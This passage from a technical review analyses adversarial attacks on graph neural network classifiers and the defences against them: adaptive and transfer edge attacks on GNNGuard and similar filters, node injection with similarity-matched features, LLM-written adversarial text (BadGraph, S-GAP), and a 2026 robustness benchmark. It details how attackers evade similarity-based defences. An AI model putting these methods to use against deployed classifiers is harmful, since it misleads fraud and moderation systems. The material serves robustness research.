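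The last column shows why an informed attacker would also delete edges. GNNGuard gives a1 the largest weight at t because a1 resembles t most. Removing that link and adding three nodes flips the label with four changes instead of seven. Under the Jaccard filter, the attacker needs four changes with or without deletion. In this example, GNNGuard therefore outperforms the filter only if the attacker cannot remove genuine links. An attacker who controls only a few fake accounts would usually be unable to remove them.

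Against the soft median with $T = 1$, three of the new nodes are enough to turn the result negative, at −0.17, whereas b1, b2 and b3 left it at 0.22. Two of those original nodes score −3 and lie further from the median, so they lose more of their weight. The new nodes are less extreme, so they keep more of theirs and do more damage. This fits the real attacks, which chose more similar neighbours.

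### Edges made for a different defence

An attacker may know that a model has a defence but not which one. To test this situation, Mujkanovic and colleagues took the edges chosen against each model and tried them on all the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the edges chosen against a model damaged it more than those chosen against any other model. The exception was the GCN under poisoning.

Knowing the defence helps an attacker more when the attack comes after training (evasion) than before it (poisoning). In poisoning, edges chosen against Pro-GNN reduce GNNGuard's score to 0.15 and the soft median's to 0.12, so an attacker who doesn't know the defence can do nearly as much harm as one who does. In evasion, GNNGuard scores at least 0.36 under edges chosen against any other model, compared with 0.15 under edges chosen against GNNGuard itself, so keeping the defence secret offers considerable protection.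 Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers are unlikely to know everything about a model, so transfer attacks remain relevant to security.

They also published the altered graphs for other researchers to use as a minimum test. A new defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust. Passing is much weaker evidence, because exposing an unusual weakness may require edges that nobody has looked for yet. GNN-SVD, for example, would have passed part of the test if the collection had left out the graphs made to attack it.

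Some later work treats the collection as if it were a full adaptive test. *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends a GNN pretrained on clean data. It keeps the GNN's parameters fixed and learns small additions to the node features, called prompts, from a few labelled nodes in the attacked graph. The results it reports as adaptive attacks use graphs from the 2022 collection that target GNN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and the Jaccard filter. None of those attackers knew about prompts, so the results only test whether attacks made for other defences transfer to this one.

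With five labels per class and GraphMAE pre-training, one of their two methods reached between 63% and 66% on all eight combinations of dataset and attacked defence. It gets extra training labels from the most confident predictions of a network that uses only node features. The attacker's edges cannot affect those labels, which may explain why the results vary so little.

### Later defences with adaptive tests

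Adaptive testing has become more common since 2022, though it is far from universal. Hou and colleagues tested RUNG with adaptive attacks, and Ngo and colleagues' benchmark includes attacks optimised against defended models, but Jia and colleagues' main comparison for KCES includes no adaptive attacks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report one of the most recent adaptive tests in *RGDM*. Their robust graph diffusion model (RGDM) learns to generate new labelled nodes and edges that connect them to the existing graph. While it learns, a selection step masks edges that seem unreliable. The defender then trains an ordinary or robust GNN on the enlarged graph. The attacker's edges remain, but the classifier has more labelled examples and some cleaner neighbourhoods to learn from.

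In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the generator, the selection step and the classifier, an existing robust GNN called SG-GSR. The attacker runs Metattack on the enlarged graph, including the generated nodes, with edge changes capped at 25% of the original number of edges. A second version of the attack also passes gradients through the selection step by replacing its threshold with a smooth function. The table gives percentage accuracy for SG-GSR alone and with RGDM.

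| Dataset | Ordinary Metattack | Attack on enlarged graph | Attack through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 / 79.1 | 74.8 / 77.8 | 74.5 / 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 / 75.3 | 69.5 / 73.4 | 69.2 / 72.4 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 / 88.8 | 84.7 / 87.6 | 84.4 / 86.6 |
| Pubmed | 87.2 / 88.6 | 84.9 / 87.2 | 84.6 / 86.3 |

RGDM keeps an advantage of 1.7 to 3.9 points under the adaptive attacks. This is larger than its advantage under ordinary Metattack, even though the adaptive attacks were designed with RGDM in mind. If they had exploited a weakness specific to RGDM, its lead should have shrunk. They may instead have exploited SG-GSR, which loses more accuracy without RGDM than with it.

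The last column suggests that a more thorough attack could do better. Passing gradients through the edge selection lowered RGDM's score by about one further point on every dataset, but lowered the score of SG-GSR alone by only 0.3. The attack did not follow the gradient through the generator's full sampling process. It also used the greedy Metattack at a single budget, whereas the 2022 study tried several attacks at many budgets and found Meta-PGD slightly stronger. Wang and colleagues write that the results do not establish immunity to arbitrary adaptive attacks.

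### Whether an attacker can imitate any property

According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, researchers tend to design a defence by examining the edges that one attack, often Nettack, chooses, finding a property that distinguishes them from genuine edges, and building a rule around it. An attacker can then restrict the search to edges without that property. Similarly, if a defence adds a term to its training loss, the attacker can add the same term to the attack loss.

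*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) had already built such a restriction into an attack. The attack forbids links between nodes whose Jaccard similarity is below 0.01, so every edge it inserts gets past the usual filter. The attacker has no labels and guesses the classes by clustering the graph. In most tests against the Jaccard filter, RGCN and Pro-GNN, the attack caused more errors than the alternatives under the same restriction. Its lead over random edges on an undefended GCN depended on the dataset. With 40% of the edges changed, the error on Cora was 29.0%, compared with 25.8% for random edges, but on Cora-ML it was 45.1%, compared with 30.8%.

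The argument depends on some harmful edges lacking the property the defence tests for. A similarity rule would stop every cross-class edge in the idealised graph that Zhu and colleagues analysed. But real papers on different subjects share words, and the attacker needs only a few pairs with enough words in common to pass the rule.

Imitating normal edges also weakens an attack, by an amount that depends on how many harmful edges pass the defence's rule. Imitation barely weakened attacks on the Jaccard filter on Cora ML. It seemed to weaken attacks on EDoG's combination of detectors much more, because single-edge attacks limited to normal-looking edges seldom succeeded, at least in a fairly simple test.

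A rule is harder to exploit if it measures something close to the harm. The Jaccard filter counts shared words, so a node with the words 100111 passes and still contributes its full score of −2. RUNG compares the same representations that it averages. In the toy graph with $\gamma = 3$, a new neighbour has to score above −1 to have any initial influence on t, and a score that mild can do little damage. Hou and colleagues' adaptive attack chose neighbours with similar representations, as expected from the argument about imitation, but RUNG still kept most of its accuracy.

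## Node injection: attackers who also choose the features

The attacks described so far mostly add edges between existing nodes, so the attacker has to take those nodes' features as they are. In node injection, the attacker creates new nodes, chooses their features and links them to existing nodes. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) gives fake user profiles, product listings and fraudulent papers as examples. Someone running fake accounts can do this without changing anyone else's data.

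### The setting and its first benchmark

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduced GRB, the library with its own version of GNNGuard. It standardised a setting from a KDD Cup 2020 contest in which teams attacked a large academic graph by adding nodes. The contest let defenders see the test nodes during training, so they could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise the injected ones. GRB hides the test nodes until training is over. The attacker sees the graph and the training labels but not the model, and attacks after training.

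GRB limits the number of new nodes and the number of edges each one can have. Every feature must stay between the smallest and largest values in the data. The features are continuous numbers, so an injected node need not correspond to any possible text.

On GRB's largest graph, an academic network of 659,574 nodes, the strongest injection attack lowered a GAT's accuracy from 68.0% to 56.6%. Accuracy fell from 59.9% to 42.4% in the third of test nodes with the fewest links, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% in the third with the most. A GAT trained on graphs that contained injected nodes lost just 0.2 points overall. Zheng and colleagues found that this adversarial training, and layer normalisation, which rescales each node's representation, worked better than defences designed for graphs. However, they tested only transfer attacks, which are designed against a different model from the one they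 are used on.

### Why injected nodes are stronger and easier to spot

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that the best injection attack on a fixed linear GNN does at least as much damage as the best attack that changes existing edges or features. If an edge attack links a target u to a node v, an injecting attacker can instead add a new node w, link it to both, and choose w's features to have the same effect on u. The attacker can then improve those features. The comparison favours injection because the budget counts w as one change, although it adds two edges.

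Suppose features in the toy graph can take any value from −1 to 1. A new node with −1 for words 1 to 3 and 1 for words 4 to 6 scores −6, whereas the lowest score among existing nodes is −3. Connecting two such nodes to t reduces its average to (7 − 12)/5 = −1, whereas the attacker needed three existing nodes to make the average negative. However, each new node has a cosine similarity of −0.58 to t, so a filter that deletes edges with negative similarity would remove both new edges.

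Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. When the attacker optimises w's features by gradient steps, the similarity between w and the target never rises and usually falls. They also prove that pruning edges between dissimilar nodes can make injection no more harmful than the edge attack it replaced. The second proof, much like Zhu and colleagues' theorem on cross-class edges, assumes that a node's class fully determines its features.

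The loss of similarity comes from optimising the features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested an attack that injected real users with their existing features, and no attacked graph had lower homophily than the training graphs.

### Adding similarity to the attack's objective

Chen, Yang and colleagues then changed the attack so that its nodes would pass such a filter. They added a reward for resemblance between each injected node and its neighbours:

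$$\max\; \ell_{\text{attack}} + \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{new}}} \text{sim}(r_u, x_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}$$

Here $V_{\text{new}}$ is the set of injected nodes, $x_u$ is a node's features, $r_u$ is the degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and sim is cosine similarity. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attacker give up more damage for more similarity. When $\lambda = 0$, this is the ordinary objective.

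They tested the objective on six datasets and 38 models in GRB's setting, using a three-layer GCN as the surrogate. The next table covers global attacks and gives the percentage accuracy of the best similarity-based defence in each case. The basic attack links the new nodes at random and optimises only their features.

| Dataset | Clean | Basic attack | Basic attack with similarity term | Strongest attack with similarity term | Features-only network |
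|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.1 | 52.6 | 42.2 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 84.9 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| arXiv | 70.8 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 45.6 | 52.5 |

The basic attack barely affected the defences on Cora and Citeseer without the similarity term. On all four datasets, the strongest attack with this term lowered the accuracy of every similarity-based defence below that of a network that ignores edges. The attacker never saw the defended models and only had to guess that they might compare features.

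Other defences were more effective. The best models with layer normalisation or adversarial training kept at least 75.3% accuracy on Cora and 63.6% on arXiv, above the features-only network. The similarity term also made the attack slightly weaker against an undefended GCN. But averaged over all the models on Cora, the term made the basic attack stronger, reducing accuracy to 56.6% instead of 61.1%.

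A defender could also check properties other than similarity. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) object in *GANI* that nodes made with this objective may still have unusual degrees or the wrong type of features. They give their own injected nodes the most common words of a randomly chosen class and sample the number of links from the degrees of genuine nodes. The attack in *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) instead gives new nodes all-zero features by default and works through the edges alone. A Jaccard filter would delete those edges, since the new nodes share no words with any other node.

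### When the features have to be readable text

An attacker on a real platform uploads a paper or a profile, and the defender's software converts it to numbers. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much damage an attack still does after this conversion. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora. GTR is a language model that turns text into embeddings.

| What the attacker injects | Defender's features | Clean, % | Attacked, % |
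|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised embeddings, without text | GTR | 87.2 | 31.1 |
| Text reconstructed from such embeddings | GTR | 87.2 | 65.8 |
| Text that GPT-3.5 wrote from a prompt | GTR | 87.2 | 80.8 |
| Text written around chosen words | Word counts | 86.5 | 47.8 |
| Text written around chosen words | GTR | 87.2 | 78.0 |

The reconstructed text did considerable damage but was incoherent, while the GPT-3.5 text was readable but had little effect. As a compromise, the last method used an attack on the word features to choose a list of words, then had a language model write a text containing them. It worked well only if the defender used the word features the attacker expected.

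Lei and colleagues also calculated how many harmful words can pass a similarity filter. If the target contains $k$ vocabulary words, the injected text at most $m$, and the filter requires a cosine similarity above $c$, the number of words from other classes can be as high as

$$b_{\max} = \max\big(\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \rfloor,\, 0\big)$$

If each text has 18 words and GNNGuard uses its released cut-off of 0.1, the attacker's text needs to share only two words with the target's, so the other 16 can come from other classes.

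The need for readable text limited the attack more than this formula suggests. To lower the accuracy of a GNNGuard-like model by 10% on Cora or Citeseer, each injected text needed roughly as many vocabulary words as the wordiest genuine paper, or more. The language model left out more of the required words as the list grew.

The defender can also classify the text directly with a language model. On Cora, a model that read each paper and its neighbours was 78.6% accurate, and the word-based attack lowered this to 74.8%. When the model read only the paper itself, injected nodes could not affect it, but its accuracy was 67.9%.

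### Changing text and edges together

The attacker may instead control the target itself, such as a seller who can rewrite a product description. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, present BadGraph, an attack that edits one node's text and edges without injecting anything:

1. Use a GNN to find a short list of nodes unlike the target.
2. Ask a language model which existing neighbour is most relevant to the target, and delete that edge.
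3. Ask it which node on the list is least related, and add an edge to that node.
4. Take a keyword from the new neighbour and have the language model rewrite the target's title around it.

The edge and the text therefore point towards the same wrong class. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora. The GCN and GraphSAGE use embeddings from SBERT, a small language model, while DeepSeek-V3 takes a description of the node and its links as input.

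| Model | Clean | Edges only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.1 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 56.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 86.0 | 70.2 | 64.3 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 25.6 | 17.0 |

Both changes together lowered the GCN's accuracy by 31 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects. Under five older edge attacks, the same GCN's accuracy was between 77.3% and 86.4%. When Chen, Wang and colleagues made the new text point to a different node from the new edge, accuracy was 63.9% instead of 56.0%. The joint attack was weaker on the arXiv network, where it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 67.0% to 59.3%.

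GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average, and it had resisted Nettack better than a GCN. It did worse here because the attacker could rewrite the features it relies on.

These losses partly depend on what counts as an error. Under BadGraph's instructions, the new title should fit the wrong class, but the evaluation still uses the original label. If the new title describes a paper on another subject, a model that changes its prediction may be right. Gosch and colleagues raised the same objection about accounts whose content changes, and it applies most strongly to the text-only results.

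Chen, Wang and colleagues also present the attack as stealthy because edge homophily on the arXiv graph stayed at 0.818. But the attack changed at most 0.26% of the edges, so this average could hardly have moved. The average also does not show whether individual edges look suspicious.

Attacks that change text without coordinating the change with an edge have generally done less damage to GNNs. Ma, Wang and Yan found them substantially less effective than edge attacks on GNNs with language-model features, and in several cases accuracy rose. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra report that text attacks typically lower the accuracy of such models by less than 5%.

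### Language models that read graphs

Some newer classifiers pass graph information to a language model, which predicts the class. In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked three such classifiers. Their text attacks replaced a few words with similar ones, so the original label is more likely to still be correct than under BadGraph. The table gives percentage accuracy for two of the three classifiers.

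| Model and dataset | Clean | Text attack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 87.8 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7 | 41.5 | 60.5 |
| LLaGA, Pubmed | 89.0 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| GraphPrompter, Pubmed | 94.4 | 72.2 | 94.1 |

Graph models that use a language model can still be vulnerable to false edges. Nettack cut LLaGA's accuracy by more than 30 points on both datasets, but barely affected GraphPrompter on Pubmed. Comparing Nettack with the text attacks favours the text attacks, because they repeatedly queried the model under attack, while Nettack chose its edges using a GCN. Training LLaGA on altered texts raised its accuracy under text attack on Cora from 46.7% to 67.9%, still well below its clean accuracy.

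The most recent test, in *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compares an attacker who can edit the target with one who can only add a node. Language-model agents choose which of the target's topics to keep and which foreign topic to introduce. They then write the text, choose the edges and revise both according to how far a surrogate GNN's confidence falls. With one readable new node and at most two edges per target, the attack changed only 0.6% to 12.7% of correct predictions, depending on the model and dataset. Editing the target's text and up to two of its edges changed 23% to 57%.

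On Cora and Pubmed, editing both text and edges changed 49.8% of correct predictions on average, compared with 25.1% for text alone and 11.7% for edges alone. Access to the target's text made a large difference, though an attacker with many fake accounts could exceed the one-node limit.

Li, Zheng and colleagues also tested a defence similar to the Jaccard filter, in which a language model rated the plausibility of each new edge from the texts of the two nodes it joined, and the filter reversed the least plausible changes. S-GAP kept at least 85% of its success rate against this defence. In the injection test on Cora, the language model rated 69% of S-GAP's edges highly plausible, compared with 67% of genuine edges and 2% of Nettack's.

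### What similarity is worth when the attacker writes the features

An attacker limited to existing nodes may find few that are both harmful and similar enough to the target for the connecting edge to keep its weight in GNNGuard. If the attacker can inject new nodes, they can write features that meet both conditions.

Suppose the toy graph has two more words, 7 and 8, which are equally common in both classes and do not affect the score. The target t now contains words 1, 2, 7 and 8. The attacker creates a node with words 4 to 8.

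| Node | Words | Score | Cosine similarity to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1, 2, 3 | +3 | 0.58 |
| a2 | 2, 3 | +2 | 0.35 |
| Injected | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | −3 | 0.45 |

The injected node resembles t more than a2 does, so any threshold that removes the injected node also removes a2, a genuine neighbour. With the weights from Zhang and Zitnik's paper, the average at t is 0.29 after two such nodes and −0.25 after three, so the defended model fails at three, as an undefended model does. In the earlier example, the existing look-alikes had to share a class A word with t, which made them less harmful, and the attacker needed seven.

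Uncertainty weights would not help here either, because a model would classify the injected node confidently. RUNG would still ignore the injected node, as it ignored b1, which has the same score. But this works only if t's own features are genuine. If the attacker can rewrite them, as in BadGraph, t's genuine neighbours are better evidence than its own text, and a defence that discounts them in favour of that text makes the attack easier.

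## The 2026 benchmark: similarity weighting against uninformed attackers and on heterophilous graphs

Real attackers often do not know which defence a model uses, and Ngo and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark around this situation. GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilous graphs, although adaptive attacks had made it perform worse than an undefended GCN in 2022. On heterophilous graphs, GNNGuard's results were either meaningless or hard to interpret.

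### How the benchmark tests a defence

Ngo and colleagues trained models 453,461 times, about 354,500 of them only to tune settings. The remaining runs tested seven attacks against four undefended GNNs and nine defences. The graphs were Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which are homophilous; Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages; and the arXiv citation network.

For each of five random splits, they chose every model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation nodes. They then did the following three times:

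1. Train the model on the clean graph.
2. Choose 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly: the 10 with the most links, the 10 with the fewest, the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest, and 10 at random.
3. Attack each node separately with one to five edge changes, chosen with an undefended surrogate.
4. Check whether the trained model's prediction changes (evasion), then retrain the model on the changed graph and check again (poisoning).

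Each published rate therefore covers 750 predictions. Compared with fixed settings, the tuning changed an attack's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 19 in some cases.

### GNNGuard on the citation networks

The next table shows the percentage of targets that each model misclassified after a single edge change, averaged over the seven attacks and the three citation networks. RUNG's figures cover only Cora and Citeseer because it exceeded the benchmark's time limit on Pubmed.

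| Model | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| RGCN | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| Jaccard filter | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| GRAND | 19.0 | 21.6 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| GNNGuard | 5.0 | 5.9 |

GNNGuard's lead is large and holds for every attack. On Cora, one edge chosen by Nettack flipped 29.6% of the GCN's targets and 6.8% of GNNGuard's. With five edges, the figures were 63.7% and 25.1%, so five edges did less damage to GNNGuard than one did to the GCN. RGCN, which weights nodes by their variance, was hardly better than no defence.

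The Jaccard filter's weak result is surprising, because it uses much the same information as GNNGuard and protected most targets in Wu and colleagues' tests. According to the benchmark's appendix, the filter deletes edges whose similarity *exceeds* a threshold, the reverse of the original rule. This may be only an error in the description, but it makes the filter's figures less reliable than the others.

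### Why the 2022 verdict was the opposite

The two studies agree where they ran the same kind of test. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested edges chosen to attack a GCN, GNNGuard scored best of any defence under poisoning and nearly best under evasion. Its advantage disappeared only when the attacker knew about the defence. Ngo and colleagues exclude such attacks by assuming that neither side knows the other's method.

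The attack budgets also differ. Targeted attacks in 2022 could change up to twice as many edges as the target had links, and at that limit nearly every target was misclassified, whatever the model. The benchmark allows at most five changes, even for a node with a hundred links. In the toy graph, an attacker who knows GNNGuard's weights and leaves the existing links in place needs seven look-alike nodes to flip t's classification, so that attack would count as a failure under a limit of five.

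GNNGuard's worst results in 2022 came from global attacks, which the benchmark does not include. A global attacker can use its whole budget on nodes whose predictions are easy to flip, whereas the benchmark's attacker must attack all 50 targets, including the best connected.

Finally, the studies' scoring methods can reward opposite behaviour. The benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. A features-only network ignores edges, so an edge attack cannot change its predictions, and its misclassification rate would be 0, a perfect result. The same network also scores 0 on the 2022 scale, where 0 means that the graph adds nothing.

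On Cora this difference probably matters little, because GNNGuard does use the edges. Zhu and colleagues measured its accuracy on the clean graph at about 80%, well above what a network achieves from word features alone. Its low misclassification rate on the citation networks is therefore good evidence that similarity weights stop attackers who do not expect them.

### What the adaptive PR-BCD test can show

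The benchmark does include one attack that uses the defended model. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly against two defences, ElasticGNN and RGCN, and found that its results differed only marginally from those of the version that attacks a surrogate. The table shows the percentage of RGCN's targets on Cora that each version flipped under evasion.

| Edges changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
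| Edges chosen against a GCN | 32.4 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Edges chosen against RGCN | 27.7 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 62.9 |

Here the better-informed attack did worse at every budget. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, because an attacker who knows the model can still use the edges chosen against the GCN. The search probably failed to find the best edges, perhaps because RGCN's random sampling makes its gradients noisy. The 2022 study guarded against this by recording the strongest of several attacks.

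For ElasticGNN on Cora, the two versions stayed within four points under evasion. Neither result applies to GNNGuard, because the adaptive version was not run against it. RGCN was also among the defences that lost least under adaptive evasion in 2022, so a small difference for RGCN would not be surprising even with a better search. The test gives no reason to doubt the 2022 finding that informed attackers can get past similarity weights.

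### Zero errors on Chameleon

On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was 0.00 for all seven attacks, at every budget, under both evasion and poisoning. Ngo and colleagues explain that GNNGuard had deleted all the edges. The average page in this network has about 32 links, so GNNGuard discarded much information before any attack.

GNNGuard scores zero because every target starts out correctly classified and the defence deletes all the edges, including the attacker's, so the prediction cannot change. Retraining makes no difference, because the retrained model also gets a graph without edges. The zeros therefore do not show that the model was accurate. A model that gave every page the same label would also score zero, since its few correct predictions would never change. Judging the defence requires its accuracy on the clean graph, which the benchmark's tables of misclassification rates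 do not include.

GNNGuard's results on Squirrel are also hard to use. Four of the attacks flipped exactly 35.73% of the targets at every budget, under both evasion and poisoning, and Nettack flipped 18.80% throughout. If the inserted edges were affecting the model in the usual way, five would do more damage than one, and different attacks would give different results. The rate also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

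These figures affect the benchmark's broader conclusion that defences work better on heterophilous graphs. For single-edge attacks, Ngo and colleagues give average misclassification rates of 16.1% on heterophilous graphs and 20.1% on homophilous ones. The heterophilous average includes GNNGuard's zeros. Both averages leave out NoisyGNN, a defence which adds random noise to a GNN and misclassified about half its targets on the two Wikipedia networks. With NoisyGNN included, the averages are almost equal, at about 21% and 20%.

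### When the attacker's edges look more normal than the genuine ones

Deleting every edge at least removes the ones the attacker inserted. Similarity weighting can do worse than this on a heterophilous graph if it deletes the genuine edges and keeps the inserted ones.

Suppose links in the toy graph normally join *opposite* classes, and t's genuine neighbours are b1, b2 and b3. A suitable model subtracts the neighbours' average score from the node's own score. On the clean graph this gives 2 + 8/3, or about 4.7, so it assigns t to class A. To flip t, the attacker now has to link it to nodes in its own class, such as a1.

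| Edges at t | No defence | GNNGuard's weights |
|---|---|---|
| b1, b2, b3 | 4.67 | 2 |
| b1, b2, b3, a1 | 3.25 | −1 |

Without a defence, the attacker would need 15 nodes like a1. GNNGuard deletes the links to b1, b2 and b3, which share no words with t, and keeps the link to a1, which shares two. A single insertion then flips the label. This works even if the attacker doesn't know about GNNGuard, because the edges that most damage the undefended model are also the ones that GNNGuard keeps.

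Tests on other heterophilous graphs confirm that GNNGuard can fail against ordinary attacks. For each target, Zhu and colleagues used Nettack to make as many changes as the target had links, then retrained the model. The table gives the percentage of targets that GNNGuard classified correctly. Zhu and colleagues did not limit the targets to nodes that were classified correctly before the attack.

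| Dataset | Edges within a class | Clean graph | Attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80% | 75.6 | 57.2 |
| FB100 (social network) | 53% | 68.9 | 0.6 |
| Snap (patents) | 13% | 31.7 | 11.1 |

On FB100, GNNGuard gave the attacked nodes no protection. The FB100 results include clean accuracy, so they are easier to interpret than the zeros on Chameleon.

Published papers still disagree about whether GNNGuard suits heterophilous graphs. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024), a survey, says it can defend them. Zhang and Zitnik based that claim on the variant that compares structural roles, which they tested on synthetic graphs whose classes were structural roles. *Towards Robust Graph Structural Learning Beyond Homophily via Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (2024) instead groups GNNGuard with the Jaccard filter and Pro-GNN as defences that rely heavily on homophily. The results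 above support the second view for GNNGuard's usual version.

The same paper cites GARNET as an alternative. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its broad pattern of links without assuming that neighbours share a class, but it makes a strong assumption about how the nodes' data are distributed. With GARNET on the benchmark's Wikipedia networks, one edge change flipped 13% to 14% of targets under evasion and 22% to 26% under poisoning.

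### RUNG on the same graphs

Ngo and colleagues name RUNG the best defence on heterophilous graphs. The next table gives the lowest and highest percentages of targets that the seven attacks flipped with one edge change.

| Dataset and setting | GCN | RUNG |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel, evasion | 1.9–69.9 | 0.3–2.7 |
| Chameleon, evasion | 3.1–62.4 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Squirrel, poisoning | 2.8–70.3 | 6.3–20.5 |
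| Chameleon, poisoning | 7.9–66.4 | 7.3–16.4 |

RUNG's evasion figures are ambiguous in the same way as GNNGuard's zeros. RUNG gives no weight to an edge whose two ends differ by more than a threshold, and many genuine edges in these graphs may exceed it. Changing links would have little effect on a model that relies mostly on each page's own features, whether or not the model was accurate.

The poisoning figures show that changing edges still affects what RUNG learns. Some of the flips are probably side effects of retraining, because any small change to the learned weights can flip a node close to the decision boundary, and a fifth of the targets were chosen for having the lowest margins. On Squirrel, Nettack flipped about 7% of RUNG's targets whether it changed one edge or five, which looks like a background rate from retraining. FGA's rate rose from 20.5% to 28.7%, so the edges themselves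 caused some of its flips.

The benchmark's appendix misinterprets some of these numbers. It describes the fall in RUNG's misclassification rate under evasion, from 18.6% on homophilous graphs to 1.5% on heterophilous ones, as a decline in robustness, and RGCN's steady rate of about 26% as a strength. A lower rate means that fewer attacks succeeded. RUNG may still be a poor classifier on heterophilous graphs, but only its accuracy on clean data could show that.

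### A simple attack that needs no model

Ngo and colleagues also tested an attack of their own, L1D-RND, as a baseline. It uses no surrogate, gradients or labels. For each change, it tosses a coin:

- To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and picks the one with the most links.
- To delete an edge, it draws a sample of the target's original neighbours and picks the one whose own features and neighbours' features have the largest total size.

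This simple attack flipped more targets than any of the six designed attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Each set of 45 combines three defended models, the three citation networks and five budgets. Nettack still had the best average rank over eight defences.

L1D-RND did best against GRAND, coming first in 26 of 30 settings. On Cora, one edge chosen by Nettack flipped 12.7% of GRAND's targets, while one change by L1D-RND flipped 34.1%. Testing GRAND with Nettack alone would therefore greatly overestimate its robustness. L1D-RND may work well here because GRAND averages features over up to eight steps, so a link to a well-connected node brings in features from a large part of the graph.

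Against a GCN on the citation networks, L1D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks, probably because degree normalisation weakens messages from the well-connected nodes the attack picks. On Squirrel the order reversed, with five changes by L1D-RND flipping 71.5% of the GCN's targets, compared with 2.1% for five changes by Nettack. The benchmark's tuning allowed GCNs that sum neighbours' messages or take their maximum instead of averaging them, which may have made well-connected neighbours more harmful.

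These reversals support the argument for adaptive attacks. Nettack and the other designed attacks choose edges that harm a GCN or a close relative, so a model that differs enough from a GCN can withstand them and still fail against a much cruder attack. L1D-RND is also fast enough to add to any evaluation. It took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 nodes in Cora with one change each, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

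### Choosing which nodes to attack

Most earlier studies chose their targets the way the original Nettack experiment did, so they seldom attacked well-connected nodes. The table shows how often undefended models misclassified nodes under evasion, averaged over four GNNs and three of the strongest attacks.

| Links at the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
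| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The decline is not perfectly steady. Nodes with 12 links in Cora had a rate of 47%, but the standard deviation was 41 points, so the figures for well-connected nodes are rough.

Choosing some targets by degree lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 points on average, and by about 15 on Pubmed. Ngo and colleagues therefore doubt that current attacks would work as well on many real networks, where nodes often have far more links than in Cora. They suggest defences should concentrate on nodes with few links, which GNNGuard's weights help least.

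The benchmark's average misclassification rate is not representative of Cora either. The 10 best-connected nodes make up a fifth of the targets but less than half a per cent of Cora's papers, which lowers the average, while the 10 nodes with the fewest links raise it. The rates are useful for comparing models on similar targets, but they do not predict how many of Cora's papers an attacker could get misclassified.

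### The limits of scale

On the arXiv network, which is small by commercial standards, only three of the seven attacks (L1D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA) finished within the benchmark's 120-hour limit. Only two models, a GCN and GraphSAGE, could be fully tested, and both were undefended, so the benchmark has no results for any defence on a graph of this size.

FGA and the projected gradient attack ran out of memory. Nettack needed about 21 minutes to choose one edge for one target, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. SGA needed about half a second per target, because it searches only a small subgraph around the target node. It was also the strongest of the three attacks that finished. Under evasion, it flipped 36.7% of the GCN's targets with one edge and 58.7% with five.

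Some defences are also slow to train. On Pubmed, RUNG took more than an hour on average, while GNNGuard took about four seconds. RUNG's long training time may be partly due to the benchmark's implementation, since Hou and colleagues ran it on the larger arXiv network. GNNGuard's speed makes it easier to use on large graphs, but Zhang and Zitnik tested its accuracy under attack on only part of the arXiv network.
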